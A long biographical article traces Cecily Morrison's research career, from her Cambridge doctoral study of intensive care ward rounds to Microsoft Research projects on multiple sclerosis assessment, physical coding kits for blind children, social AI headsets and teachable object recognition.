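# Cecily Morrison: from human-computer interaction research at Cambridge to Microsoft Research

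## Education and doctoral research in a Cambridge hospital

Cecily Morrison is a computer scientist who studies how people and artificial intelligence systems work together, mostly with disabled people as design partners. She earned her doctorate at the University of Cambridge, worked on technology in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and is now a senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research Cambridge.

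Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems, alone and in groups. Much of her later work also draws on machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples are called training data, and the answers that people attach to them are called labels. For example, a photograph of a mug might have the label "mug". Computer vision is software that extracts information from images or video, such as which object or person is in view.

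### From folk music to computing

Morrison graduated in 2002 from Barnard College, a women's college in New York. Barnard gives her major as ethnomusicology, the study of music within the culture that makes it, while Microsoft calls it anthropology. In Microsoft's profile *Cecily Morrison*, she recalls starting out in mathematics and economics, with the approval of her father, an engineer, and then changing subject "much to his chagrin". Anthropology appealed to her because it was systematic, and she compares how it treats people and cultures to how mathematics treats numbers.

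Morrison took up the bagpipes after a trip with her parents to a Highland Games, a festival of Scottish culture. As a student, she was set on a career in the arts. She then spent a couple of years in Hungary on a Fulbright, a US government scholarship for study abroad, researching the role of traditional music, particularly bagpipe music, in the country's changes of political regime.

She also started teaching children there. In a Microsoft Research (2019) podcast interview, she says she worked with them on robotics because it was fun, and came to think that somebody could build much better technology for children to use together in a classroom. She thought she had to learn some computing first, so she took a diploma in computer science at Cambridge. The titles of her publications reflect this change. Siddharthan (2007), in *Cecily Morrison*, ran them through a program that extracts topics,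 which produced "invented traditions" and folk song for 2000 to 2004, and "tangible interaction" and "motion captured dance" for 2005 to 2007.

The classroom project never happened. A chance to do research in healthcare came up, and she took her doctorate in a hospital.

### *Bodies-in-Space*

Morrison, a member of Darwin College, submitted her thesis in August 2009, and the university's Computer Laboratory published it in March 2010 as a 147-page report, *Bodies-in-Space*. She begins by observing that HCI had mostly dealt with one person at a desk, giving the machine their full attention. In a meeting or on a hospital ward, people attend mainly to each other, and they do much of that with their bodies. "Bodies-in-space" is her term for how people position and hold themselves to keep a social interaction going while technology supports the group. She asks how researchers and designers can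 take account of this.

After reviewing earlier attempts in HCI and the social sciences, Morrison gives a chapter to each of four methods. The first is a way of seeing bodies-in-space, meaning analysing what a group is doing. The second is a notation for recording them. The third is a way to adjust them, which she calls "choreograph", a word borrowed from dance, and the fourth is a way to study them in the laboratory. The methods build on one another to some degree, since a designer who cannot describe how a group stands will struggle to change it on purpose.

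All of this research was done in a single intensive care unit, as part of an assessment of its new electronic patient record. *Crucible Network for Research in Interdisciplinary Design* (Blackwell and Good, 2026) lists Alan Blackwell, David Good, Matthew Jones of Cambridge's business school, and Alain Vuylsteke, a consultant at the hospital, as collaborators on Morrison's thesis project. Crucible was a Cambridge network, founded in 2001, that brought technologists together with researchers from the arts, humanities and social sciences. Morrison, an ethnomusicologist studying how doctors stand around a screen, broadly fit that purpose.

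### The ward-round study

The hospital was Papworth, which specialises in heart and lung care. In *Electronic patient record use during ward rounds* (2008), Morrison, Jones and colleagues compared how its intensive care staff interacted before and after the unit switched from paper to electronic records.

The unit had 25 beds and about 200 staff, at least 30 of them on duty at any time. Around 70% of admissions were patients recovering from heart surgery, and half of all patients left within three days. Each morning a team of eight to ten people walked from bed to bed: the consultant (the senior doctor in charge), two registrars (more junior doctors), nurses of three ranks, a pharmacist, a dietician and a physiotherapist. They had to see every patient before the day's new surgical patients arrived. At each bed a registrar presented the patient, the consultant led a discussion, and the team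 set a plan for the day. The roles stayed the same but the people in them changed, so the team could not rely on knowing each other well to keep the discussion orderly.

Under the old system, an A3 paper observation chart lay flat on the nurse's table with a drug chart, a plan for the day and a binder. On 6 November 2006 the unit began using MetaVision, a commercial system from iMDsoft. The unit's medical lead wanted legible prescriptions, closer adherence to guidelines and better data for research. The software ran without major faults, and staff could alter its screens as they went along, but the physical arrangement caused problems. The record now appeared on a 19-inch monitor on a trolley at the end of each bed, and cables to the ceiling limited how far anyone could move it.

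Morrison filmed the rounds one month before the change, then four months and one year after it. Each time she recorded six randomly chosen patient discussions, always led by the same consultant. She also watched rounds without filming, including those of other consultants. Jones carried out three sets of interviews with seven members of staff, with the same people where schedules allowed.

The team interpreted the footage using a theory by Adam Kendon, a scholar of gesture and face-to-face interaction. People talking in a group tend to arrange themselves around a space that all of them can see into and reach. Kendon called this arrangement an F-formation. Its members negotiate the conversation, often without noticing, by changing where they stand, which way they face and how they hold their bodies. Leaning towards the middle, for example, can be a request to speak. Using this theory, Morrison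 and her co-authors examined how the talk moved from one topic to the next at each stage, and how somebody who was not speaking joined in.

When the team used paper charts, they stood in a horseshoe around the table at the end of the bed, with the consultant at its head and his hands spread over the charts. He directed the discussion with his hands. When he pointed at a figure, registrars often changed their presentation to match, and when he pulled another chart into the middle, the topic changed too. The others could join in without speaking by leaning into the circle, which usually made him turn towards them, or by putting a chart in front of him and leaving him to raise the matter. Asking aloud got a terse answer or none. Paper also allowed side conversations, because a pharmacist and a nurse could pick up a chart, turn towards it together and still monitor the main discussion.

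In the first week with the screen, the team tried to form a single ring around the computer, but nobody could see it. They settled into two rings, one behind the other, and still stood that way four months later. The consultant, who usually held the mouse, could direct only the inner ring's attention, and people's eyes wandered in the outer ring. People could no longer join the conversation by leaning in or putting down a chart, so they had to interrupt out loud, which had been the least welcome method under the old arrangement. Doctors and nurses talked to each other less. Side conversations also became harder because people in different rings could hear but not see each other.

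Six months after the change, the researchers showed images from the films to the hospital group managing the new system and discussed with them what had happened to the ward round. The group included the consultant who had been filmed.

By the one-year mark, staff again stood in a single ring, this time around the patient. The consultant stood upright and further back from the screen, where the others could see his face and follow his gaze. He could also notice whose attention had drifted, and twice he brought someone back with a question. Staff who wanted to speak stepped into the horseshoe, or waited until he had logged out, moved away from the computer and asked whether there was anything else. Morrison and colleagues report that staff looked at and touched the patient far more than before, and that they joined the discussion more readily without first asking to speak.

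Some features of the old ward round did not return. Side conversations stayed rare, and the pharmacist, who used to correct drug charts during the round, now listened and made her changes afterwards. Several people said they prepared more beforehand because they could not see the screen. Jobs that the team had once done at the same time were now done one after another. The study does not measure whether this took more time over the whole morning.

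Few of the team could see the screen that showed the record. The hospital had considered projecting it on a wall for a seated meeting, but that would have left out the patient and the nurse at the bedside. Larger monitors cost too much. The computer scientists tried handheld devices, which would have let the team stand anywhere, but the early results were disappointing. People looked down at the devices, then found it hard to follow what the others were doing and talked less. Paper printouts with basic information for each member did help, which Morrison and colleagues admit is ironic. They explain that the sheets helped staff turn towards the conversation. Staff probably had little reason to keep looking at a page with a few facts on it, whereas a full record would have encouraged them to browse, though the study did not test this.

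The other remedies concerned the team's habits. A break in the ring the team stands in is the first sign that the equipment is getting in the way. For hospitals with time for training, Morrison and Blackwell had devised exercises in which a team stands in deliberately odd formations and then discusses what it would like to change in the technology or its own behaviour. Where time is short, the advice to whoever leads the round is to aim for a conversation and be wary of how much there is to look at on the screen.

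### How far the evidence goes

The study filmed one consultant, Vuylsteke, in 18 discussions on one unit. He was also an author. He helped design the study, knew its purpose throughout, helped draft the article, and had seen the images before the last round of filming. His colleagues analysed the footage without him, which gives some protection against bias. Even so, the one-year films show only what the team managed after its leader had watched the problem on video, so we can't tell what would have happened if nobody had pointed it out. There was also no second unit for comparison, so simple familiarity with the system could account for part of the recovery.

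The researchers defend their method by arguing that each kind of evidence makes up for gaps in the others. Video records small shifts of posture that an observer on the spot would miss, observation takes in what lies outside the frame, and interviews let the researchers check their reading of the films with the people in them. They left out quantitative measures because the setting was so complex and the staff so specialised that numbers probably would not apply to other hospitals. That is a fair reason not to generalise from numbers but a weaker one for publishing none, since "less" talk between doctors and nurses is a claim about quantity, and a count of who spoke in each discussion would have let readers judge the size of the difference. The article also does not measure patients' health, and relies on earlier research for the link between teamwork and outcomes.

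Possible bias from funding is a smaller concern. iMDsoft and its British distributor had contributed to Vuylsteke's research funds, and Blackwell and Good list iMDsoft and Boeing as funders of the wider project, but the main finding is hardly favourable to the product. The four-month result is also the most convincing part of the study because its cause is plain. Ten people cannot all see a 19-inch screen, and those who cannot see what is being discussed have trouble joining in.

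### Hospital technology after the doctorate

MetaVision's adjustable screens led Morrison to study what happens when hospital staff customise a clinical system themselves. She published papers on this in 2009 and 2010 with Blackwell, later joined by Vuylsteke. She then led a comparison of five such systems. The Crucible Network's *Information systems in critical care* describes it as a study of how each unit's choices affected the way it produced data, coordinated care and made decisions. Another of her projects combined pictures from SenseCam, a wearable camera, with heart recordings to support memory during therapy for people with cognitive impairments.

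In the 2019 interview, Morrison says that before joining Microsoft she spent four years in the NHS, helping it put existing technologies into practice. She does not name a hospital or trust. The Crucible Network's undated profile, *Cecily Morrison*, describes her as a post-doctoral researcher in Cambridge's Engineering Design Centre, working on technology that supports clinicians, so for at least some of those years she may have held a university post and worked in hospitals. If the four years directly followed her thesis, they ran from about 2009 to 2013.

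*Clinical Information Systems in Critical Care* (Morrison, Jones and Bracken, 2013), a handbook for clinicians and managers, came out at the end of that period. It advises on choosing a system, maintaining its data and protecting confidentiality. It also covers the idea of the paperless record, which the Papworth printouts had already called into some doubt.

She remembers the NHS work as important and very hard. She told Microsoft Research that the organisation was enormously complex and a mistake could seriously harm a patient, which left little room for trying things out. Staff fear of technology was not the difficulty. She had also come to think that copying what people already do is the easiest way to imagine a new technology but seldom leads to a good one. She wanted to keep building things that affected people's lives without having to deliver a service every day, and she moved to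 Microsoft to work on Assess MS, a project that applied computer vision to multiple sclerosis.

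## Joining Microsoft Research: multiple sclerosis assessment and a programming kit for blind children

Morrison joined Microsoft Research Cambridge in about 2012 or 2013. In the January 2019 interview with Microsoft Research, she says her older son, then six, arrived just before she started. *ASSESS MS* (Morrison, Corish and Sellen, 2014) presented an early prototype of the system for assessing multiple sclerosis in July 2014.

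She worked in the Human Experience & Design group, which studied everyday life to guide the design of new systems. Abigail Sellen managed the group, according to Multiple Sclerosis News Today's *Assess MS* (2016), and co-authored several of Morrison's papers about the project. Morrison calls her a boss and mentor, and credits her with building great technology while making room for people's needs in their personal lives.

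### Helping a camera to see

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a chronic inflammatory disease of the central nervous system that can cause tremor, numbness, weakness and cognitive difficulties. Its course is hard to predict, with some patients declining within a couple of years and others living for decades with minor symptoms. Novartis, a Swiss pharmaceutical company, wanted a more reliable way to tell whether its treatments were working, and asked Microsoft for a "neurologist in a box". Morrison thought this was the wrong goal. She believed machines are bad at helping a patient decide about care but good at repeating a task consistently. After long discussions, the partners settled on a tool that would measure movement and leave the interpretation to the neurologist and patient.

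Neurologists already had a measure, the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 (normal) to 10 (death from MS). They ask the patient to perform set movements, such as stretching an arm out to the side and then touching the nose, grade each symptom, usually from 0 to 4, and combine the grades into a total. But the scale doesn't define the exact boundary between a tremor graded 1 and one graded 2. Two neurologists may grade the same patient differently, and one neurologist may judge differently at the next examination a year later. A higher score can therefore mean that the patient got worse or only that the grading changed. Having so few grades is meant to help examiners agree, but it also hides small changes. According to Microsoft Research's *Assessing Multiple Sclerosis with Kinect*, the variation in grading forces drug trials to recruit large numbers of patients, which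 makes them slow and expensive.

Assess MS used Kinect, a camera made for Xbox games that records how far away each point in the picture is. The plan was to film patients doing the standard movements and train software to grade them. In the first recordings, cameras were tilted, people strayed out of the frame, and sparkly trousers made one patient's legs partly vanish. Some clinicians stood between the patient and the camera to demonstrate a movement, and some began the nose-touching test with the patient's arm in front instead of to the side. A neurologist can ignore such differences, but a learning algorithm may classify them as signs of disease.

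*Usability and Acceptability of ASSESS MS* (Morrison, 2015) describes the resulting device, a box on wheeled legs with the Kinect on top. A screen facing the patient played simple line animations of each movement. The health professional used a tablet on a movable arm at the back, which drew them out of the camera's view, and carried a remote control so that they could go and steady the patient. The tablet showed the camera image, with a crossbar for centring the patient and a distance reading.

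The trainers also explained to staff, in rough terms, that the software would compare each new patient with earlier ones, so someone who did a movement wrongly could look more disabled than they were. Staff who knew this tried harder to get the movements right. Morrison says people are quite willing to help a machine see, as long as they understand that it does not see the way a person does.

After an hour's training, six neurologists and six nurses at three hospitals in Switzerland and the Netherlands tried the device on 51 patients. All of them completed their recordings. Nobody blocked the camera, and patients performed 405 of 415 movements as instructed (97.6%). That figure covers only the seated movements and leaves out each professional's first two examinations, so it makes the results look somewhat better than they were. Distance was a weakness. In 134 of 368 recordings the patient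 was more than 18 cm from the intended position, apparently because staff judged by the furniture instead of the number on the screen. Examinations took an average of 27 minutes at first and 19 minutes by each professional's last one.

Patients liked the system more than the professionals did. Several neurologists felt it intruded on their relationship with the patient, and one described the examination as "a threesome". Nurses did not have this complaint and welcomed the instructions. They recorded patients as well and as quickly as the neurologists did, which suggests hospitals could have used the device without a specialist in the room.

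### Labels from comparisons

The software needed a label for each film as well as good recordings. Neurologists could supply their usual scores, but software trained on inconsistent scores would learn the inconsistency. In *Setwise Comparison*, Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (2016) report that four clinicians discussed 100 films and agreed on a score for each. When the clinicians later scored some of these films again, mixed in with several hundred others, they gave the agreed score only 23% to 69% of the time.

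People are better at judging which of two patients has the worse tremor than at giving each tremor a score. The team therefore showed neurologists pairs of films and asked which patient was more disabled, or whether they were equal. Agreement improved, but Morrison recalls that the work was so tedious that the team nearly lost all its clinicians. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of films, from 4,950 pairs with 100 films to 44,850 with 300.

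The solution came from TrueSkill, an algorithm for matching players of Xbox games. It gives every player an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty, and adjusts both after each game. In the new system, called SorTable, a neurologist sorted eight films at a time from least to most disability shown, stacking any that looked equal, and TrueSkill treated the order as the result of a game between the eight films. Each set shared some films with others, so if film A showed more tremor than B in one set, and B more than C in another, the algorithm could estimate how A compared with C although nobody had compared them directly.

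This saves a lot of time. In the team's experiment, a neurologist typically took 4.2 seconds to compare a pair and 128 seconds to sort a set, and ten sets were enough for 40 films. At those speeds, comparing every pair among 100 films would take almost six hours, while sorting them in about 25 sets would take less than one. Sarkar and colleagues expected the work to grow in proportion to the number of films, which may be slightly optimistic. In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach with Elo, the chess rating system. They found that the comparisons needed grew a little faster than the number of items but were still far fewer than all possible pairs.

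Eight neurologists from outside the project labelled the same 40 films both ways, at least three days apart. Sorting sets took 24 minutes on average, compared with 78 for pairs, and agreement between neurologists rose from 0.70 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had expected the faster method to be somewhat less consistent. The neurologists did not find sorting sets more mentally demanding. The group was small, though, and judged only one movement. All eight worked at the same hospital because the films could not leave it.

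Neurologists could also agree with each other and still be wrong, so *Setwise comparison* (2019), a medical-journal article on the experiment, checks the new ratings against other measures. The ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with conventional tremor scores and 0.64 with a timed test of putting pegs into holes. The peg test is the more independent check because it doesn't rely on a neurologist's judgment. Its moderate correlation with the ratings is about what one would expect if the films captured real disability but only part of what slows a hand down.

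By 2019 the team had made recording and labelling work in hospitals, but better labels had not been enough to produce the automatic measurement that Novartis wanted. In February 2016, Microsoft's *From gaming system to medical breakthrough* described a proof of concept based on a limited number of patients, with wider testing to follow. Three years later Morrison said that the team had data from more than 500 patients but had paused the project because machine learning could not yet detect fine enough differences. She expected that to change within a couple of years. *Automation of clinical assessments via machine learning and paired comparisons* identifies two underlying difficulties: patient numbers are often too small for standard methods, and a coarse scale cannot confirm that a finer measurement is right. Comparing films helps only with the second.

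### From blocks to beads

Project Torino began with Morrison's older son, who is blind. When he was about 18 months old, she was looking into technology for blind children and wondered how many blind people had helped to design it. She ran a one-day workshop where children she had met through him could invent their own technology, using a kit that turned light into sound. One girl, whose sight ranged from almost perfect to almost none depending on the light, designed a hat that adjusted the light. A seven-year-old boy made a robot to find out which rooms in his imaginary castle had windows, because his mother had told him that sighted people like windows.

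That was supposed to be the end of it, but parents got in touch the same week to ask how their children could learn to code, and Morrison did not know. Children aged seven to eleven usually start with languages such as Scratch, in which they drag blocks around a screen to make animations. A blind child cannot find the blocks or see the result.

Morrison remembers that adding assistive tools to existing programming languages failed and made a child cry. *Torino* (Morrison, Villar and colleagues, 2018) describes the attempt, which used Sonic Pi, a language for making music from typed text instead of blocks. The researchers added enlarged letters and a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. One boy changed each number he found and played the program to hear what happened. He didn't realise that the lines were inside a loop, an instruction to repeat them, and became visibly agitated.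 His mother then wrote out the program in braille, and he understood it. A screen reader reads one line at a time, so the child has to remember the rest. Experienced adults can do that, but it is hard for an eight-year-old who does not yet know what a loop is.

Four visually disabled children aged eight to twelve worked with the researchers in four workshops. They brought in objects they liked to touch, and the favourite was a stretchy rubber monkey that responded differently to every pull. Magnetic building blocks were less popular, because blind children kept knocking over their constructions while trying to feel the shape. The children rarely picked up square blocks but constantly turned rounded pieces in their hands. When the researchers offered blocks with wires, both pairs of children came up with the loop before anybody had taught it to them, by plugging a block's wire back into the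 same block and guessing that this would make it repeat.

The result was a string of plastic beads, which the researchers later called pods. Each bead is one line of code. A play bead makes a sound, a pause bead makes a silence, and a loop bead repeats whatever the child attaches to it. Dials and buttons change the sound and its length, and the child hears each change immediately. The string plugs into a hub, which plays the program as music or a story. Up to four strings can run at the same time. A child can read the whole program by running a hand along the beads, which stay connected if knocked by accident.

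The kit's small size turned out to help. Morrison's favourite example is a girl trying to program "Jingle Bells" just before Christmas, who did not have enough beads for the last two words. In the paper's sample version, one string rings a bell and another sings the words. The first line of the chorus has eight words, counting repeats, so with the bell it needs nine play beads, but the kit had only seven. Her mother sang "Jingle Bells, Jingle Bells…", and the girl saw that she could put those two words in a loop. The words then needed only six play beads, plus one for the bell. With unlimited beads, she could have finished the song without understanding loops.

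### Testing the kit

Ten children aged seven to twelve, four of them fully sighted, tried the first prototype in pairs, mostly over three sessions. By the end, all ten could trace a simple sequence by touching, pointing to or naming each bead as it played. The physical kit also helped them work together. One sighted girl told her blind partner that a bead was "there", which meant nothing to him, so she handed it to him. Loops of more than three beads were hard to follow, and blind children struggled with the hub's downward-facing sockets.

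These sessions show what children could do with expert help. Morrison taught them herself, and four of the ten children had already helped to design the kit. The researchers therefore redesigned it for manufacture, added conditional statements ("if this, then that") and a teachers' guide of over 100 pages, and sent it to people, most of whom had never programmed. *Physical Programming for Blind and Low Vision Children at Scale* (Morrison, Villar and colleagues, 2019) reports on 75 children and 30 teachers (six of them parents) across 24 places in the UK over a three-month term.

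They originally allocated sets for 112 children. Two large sites withdrew before their sets arrived and another lost its IT coordinator, so most of the losses had little to do with the kit.

On average, the children rated their coding ability at two stars out of five before the term and four afterwards. Their interest in coding and their view of how useful it would be started fairly high and did not change significantly. Teachers reported that children at every site had learned programming concepts. Some described wider benefits, such as a blind boy with autism concentrating for an hour at a time and starting to use the debugging process on problems away from the kit.

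These results are weaker evidence of learning than they may seem. The ratings come from 59 children who had completed at least eight hours and returned both questionnaires, with no comparison group. The children took no test because no suitable one existed for young blind children, and the teachers judging their progress were often learning the subject themselves. Confidence is still valuable, particularly for children who had been left out of computing lessons. Some teachers struggled to connect the pods with ordinary computer code, and many overlooked the feature that read programs aloud as text.

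### Three principles, and Code Jumper

Morrison explains Torino using three principles of inclusive design, which she and her colleagues credit to Microsoft's Inclusive Design toolkit. Inclusive design means designing with people that existing products exclude, then extending the result to others.

"Recognise exclusion" treats disability as a mismatch between a person and their surroundings. On this view, a blind child cannot use Scratch because its designers chose to make everything visual. "Learn from diversity" means treating disabled people as a source of ideas. Morrison told Barnard College that the researchers first thought of turning blocks on a screen into blocks on a table, and that the children showed them they needed something to hold.

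"Design for one, extend to many" means considering who else might benefit from a design made for one person. A phone that works with one hand suits someone with one arm, someone with a broken arm or a parent holding a baby. The researchers therefore gave Torino bright colours as well as distinctive shapes, and no braille labels. Of about 25,000 visually disabled children in the UK, fewer than 1,000 learn only by touch, and many registered as blind can see colour. The researchers also wanted sighted classmates to use the kit, so that blind children could learn alongside them.

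The trials give this last hope limited support. The sighted children in the first trial used the beads without difficulty, but none of the 59 children in the later questionnaire results is listed as sighted. Many teachers in that trial rejected joint lessons as difficult and a nuisance, and some were disappointed when children had to take turns. Other teachers made joint lessons work, including one who brought together four children from different schools to write a story about cuddly toys and called the kit "an equal playing field". Morrison and colleagues respond that cultural change takes time and technology cannot bring it about alone. That is reasonable, but it means that a product open to everybody can still end up being used in one-to-one lessons for blind children.

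In Microsoft's profile of her, Morrison recalls showing Torino to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "This has to happen." Microsoft announced on 22 January 2019 that it would transfer the technology to the American Printing House for the Blind, a non-profit organisation in Louisville, Kentucky, according to the company's *Project Torino*. The product was named Code Jumper, and the organisation planned to offer it with teaching materials to children around the world over the next five years. Morrison's Microsoft Research page still lists Torino among the projects she has worked on.

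## AI for blind people: Project Tokyo and teachable object recognition

Project Tokyo began in early 2016, when senior leaders at Microsoft challenged researchers to build AI that could do more than fetch sports scores or identify objects. According to Microsoft's *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces*, Morrison led the project with Ed Cutrell, a researcher at the company's laboratory in Redmond, Washington. They chose to work with blind people partly because, as Morrison told Microsoft Research in 2019, blind people already used voice assistants heavily and could imagine what should come next, while most people at the time regarded the assistants as toys.

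The researchers first followed a group of athletes and spectators with varying levels of sight from the UK to the 2016 Paralympics in Rio. Cutrell was struck by how much sighted people learn by glancing around a room, including who is there and whether anyone wants to talk. In later workshops, a participant in India described arriving at a relative's house and wondering whether a cousin was there. A British doctor wanted to know how people were reacting to bad news.

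### From one photograph to a whole room

Most computer vision tools for blind people at the time answered a question about a single photograph, such as what is in a tin. That answer stays correct, but a description of a room full of people can be out of date within seconds, and a list of names is not much use without knowing where each person is. Morrison told Barnard College that people need "ongoing and spatial" information to take part in something as complex as a social occasion.

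The prototype was a modified HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that normally projects holograms into the wearer's view. The team removed the lenses, which made it lighter and kept it from blocking any sight the wearer had. Grayson, Thieme and colleagues introduced the system in *A Dynamic AI System for Extending the Capabilities of Blind People* (2020). Martin Grayson, the first author, is a software engineer at the Cambridge laboratory who demonstrated the headset and ran many of the sessions with users. Microsoft Research's *Project Tokyo* lists him and Cutrell among the company's current project members.

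*Social Sensemaking with AI* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) explains how the system worked. Four cameras covered about 160 degrees. One program found people's bodies in the images, and another compared their faces with those of people who had registered. Other programs estimated where each person was looking and what they were doing. The system used the results to map everybody within four metres, including people the wearer had since turned away from, and updated the map 12 to 15 times a second. Speakers above the ears then played sounds and names that seemed to come from each person's direction. The software needed two large graphics processors, which sat in a separate box.

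Eight blind or partially sighted adults helped develop the system. *Interpretability as a Dynamic of Human-AI Interaction* (Thieme, Cutrell and colleagues, 2020) describes three modes, which the wearer selected with a wrist controller. "Overview" gave the number of people present, then details of each one. "Person in front" named whoever the wearer faced, and "ambient" played a quiet sound for each person at regular intervals. Anja Thieme was then a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, studying machine learning for health and accessibility.

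Having several modes also helped people catch mistakes. The system could count people by detecting their bodies but needed a clear view of a face to name someone, so the count and the names might not match. In one session, a blind man heard that Martin was close by but last seen ten seconds ago, and doubted that he was still there. He then heard that an unknown person was near him, followed by Martin's name again. The overview gave a total of three people, and he worked out that the unknown person had been Martin. Thieme and colleagues give this example but do not count how often users caught or missed errors.

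Several testers felt awkward about constantly turning their heads to find out who was there. The team added a spoken overview of names and a chime that played when somebody was looking at the wearer. They left the person's name out of the chime so that the wearer would turn to find out who it was, much as a sighted person might.

### Theo and the PeopleLens

The researchers then adapted the system for children and called it PeopleLens. Many children born blind struggle to make friends their own age, even when they speak well and very much want friends. For seven months the team worked with Theo, a 12-year-old blind boy who knew the researchers from the work that led to Code Jumper. He found it hard to locate his friends at school, and often put his head on the desk while people talked to him.

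In the first laboratory session, Theo tried the features one at a time and kept asking to use them all at once. The researchers let him in the second session, and by the end he had flopped on the floor, exhausted. They cut the system back to reading out a name when he looked directly at someone. A short "bump" meant that a body was in view, and a woodblock sound changed pitch to guide his gaze to the face. Looking directly at the face also gave the camera a better picture.

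The recognition software was weaker than these descriptions suggest. The team tested it on 14 minutes of footage showing 18 children doing ordinary school activities. In individual frames, it detected people with 79% accuracy but named them with only 18%. The wearer heard better results because the system combined many frames and he could adjust his head. Morrison and colleagues say this improvement is much harder to measure, so it is unclear how often Theo heard the right name.

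Theo had said he wanted to find his friends, but when he first wore the headset at school, he used it to keep track of his teachers. His mother was not surprised. "Knowing where the adults are keeps you from getting in trouble," she said. At a family lunch he wore it for 54 minutes and moved his head from side to side 28 times, which made the headset repeat the names of people he was already talking to. The researchers suspect this refreshed his memory of where those people were, but Theo had not noticed he was doing it.

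His family saw a change at that lunch. He turned towards people before speaking, and his grandmother said that "now it's his whole person" talking to her, whereas before it had been his ear. He had more difficulty in a school drama class, where he wandered through the middle of groups and ignored people he was not interested in, although the system was identifying them. A child can know where people are without realising that three of them standing close together are having a conversation.

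Cutrell called Theo's experience "a case of one" and said the change might have happened anyway. It is also debatable whether a blind child should have to learn to face people at all, since this is mainly a custom of sighted people. Morrison and colleagues accept that people could show attention in other ways and say this needs more research.

*Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) adds results from a pilot with three boys, aged 7, 11 and 13. It describes 17 games that a psychologist and a speech therapist helped to write. In one, people sit around a table and each makes a chosen sound when the child looks at them, so he can conduct a tune by turning his head. Each boy used the device for a total of 67 to 113 minutes over six to ten weeks. All the adults teaching them gave it the top rating for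 teaching social interaction, but found the heavy computer box a nuisance.

One game went wrong because the cameras could not follow people behind the child, a known weakness. Players were supposed to swap places in front of him, but one family played at a table against a wall and swapped places behind him. The system kept announcing people in their old positions, while the boy could smell who was really there. The pilot did not measure whether anyone's social skills improved, and because of the pandemic, only one boy used the device at school.

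By 2022 the PeopleLens ran on lightweight glasses connected to a phone, but it was not for sale. In *PeopleLens*, Microsoft Research announced a three-month study for children aged 5 to 11, led by the University of Bristol and starting that September.

### People who did not choose to be filmed

The headset's camera also captures the people around the wearer. In the 2019 interview, Morrison argued that bystanders should get enough feedback from a system to make choices about it. The team therefore put a strip of lights on top of the headset. A white light followed the nearest person and turned green when the wearer heard that person's name. An earlier version tracked everybody at once, so nobody could tell which light was theirs.

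Some bystanders used the light to adjust their position until the system recognised them, and others occasionally used it to hide. The light was less helpful to people further away, who had no light of their own. The three boys in the pilot did not have the lights, because the team could not get a suitable battery certified for use without a researcher present.

At Theo's school, the system could have named 30 children, and the parents of 23 allowed it to learn their child's face. The team discarded the photographs straight after training and recorded no video or sound in the drama classes. In the 2022 version, registering a person turned their photographs into a list of numbers that no other system could match to a face. For an unregistered person, the system played a sound but never gave a name. These measures strongly protect people's identities, but someone can avoid being detected only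 by stepping out of view.

### Teaching a phone to recognise an object

Project Tokyo also convinced Morrison that no single system would suit every blind person, because people differ so much in what they can see and what they already know. Her answer is teachable AI, which users adapt by giving it their own examples. An ordinary object recogniser may recognise keys, but it cannot identify which ones are yours. With a teachable one, you film a few short clips of your keys and give them a name, and the model learns to find them.

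Morrison's team did not invent teachable object recognisers. Hernisa Kacorri of the University of Maryland led an early study in which eight blind adults trained recognisers with photographs. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022), which Kacorri co-wrote, summarises the difficulties she found. Participants could take 30 photographs in about a minute, but they struggled to frame the object, find the side with the logo and check the quality of the pictures. Other researchers added sounds and vibrations to help users aim the camera. Hong and colleagues built an app that warned users when a photograph was blurred, cut off the object or included their hand. Twelve blind people tried it at home and took fewer badly cropped pictures, although many found the training tedious.

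These tools use few-shot learning, in which a model learns something new from a handful of examples. Developers first train the model on many people's objects so that it gets good at learning objects in general. The user then supplies a few examples of their own things, which the model learns to look for in new places.

Such a model needs realistic data for the first step, but most existing collections consisted of clear, well-framed pictures. In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) presented 3,822 videos of 486 objects, which 77 blind or low vision people filmed on their phones. Research papers use "blind or low vision" (BLV) for people with no sight or with sight that glasses cannot fully correct. The videos show keys, wallets, white canes and several kinds of remote control, often blurred, badly lit or half hidden by a hand. Daniela Massiceti, the first author, was a machine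 learning researcher at Microsoft, and the team included researchers from City, University of London.

The team asked for video because a moving camera is more likely than a single photograph to capture the object. Hong and colleagues preferred photographs because people have to learn how to film and a video may reveal more of their home. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the choice probably depends on whether the user finds it harder to aim a photograph or to film a video.

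Contributors filmed most objects both alone, in "clean" videos, and among other things, in "clutter" videos. In the harder version of the ORBIT test, a model learns each object from clean videos and must then recognise it in clutter videos, which is roughly what a person looking for their keys needs. The researchers trained models on videos from 44 people and tested them on videos from 17 others, so that a model could not do well by memorising objects from the training videos.

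Massiceti and colleagues tried four few-shot methods and concluded that there was "massive scope" for improvement. Training on older few-shot datasets was not enough for good results. Other researchers have since used ORBIT to test newer AI. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) uses 1,069 ORBIT clips to evaluate language models that accept images and video.

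### Find My Things

Morrison then led the development of an app based on this approach. Microsoft Research's *Find My Things* describes how the user records four short videos of an object, from different angles and against different backgrounds. The phone learns to identify the object in a couple of seconds. To find it later, the user picks it from a list and scans the room, and the app guides them to within arm's reach using sound, vibration and images on the screen.

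Eight blind or low vision people aged 14 to 25 helped design it in three day-long workshops over four months. Microsoft called them citizen designers. One was Karolina Pakėnaitė, who is deafblind and cannot go anywhere if she loses her bus pass. She pointed out that vibration helps people who cannot hear the phone and people who do not want it to talk loudly in public.

Other changes came from watching how the group held their phones. The three who read braille usually held them flat, while the five who read print held them upright at an angle, so the filming instructions had to work for both. The researchers had also planned sound cues for users to follow while filming, but the designers showed that it was better to tell people only when the object had left the picture.

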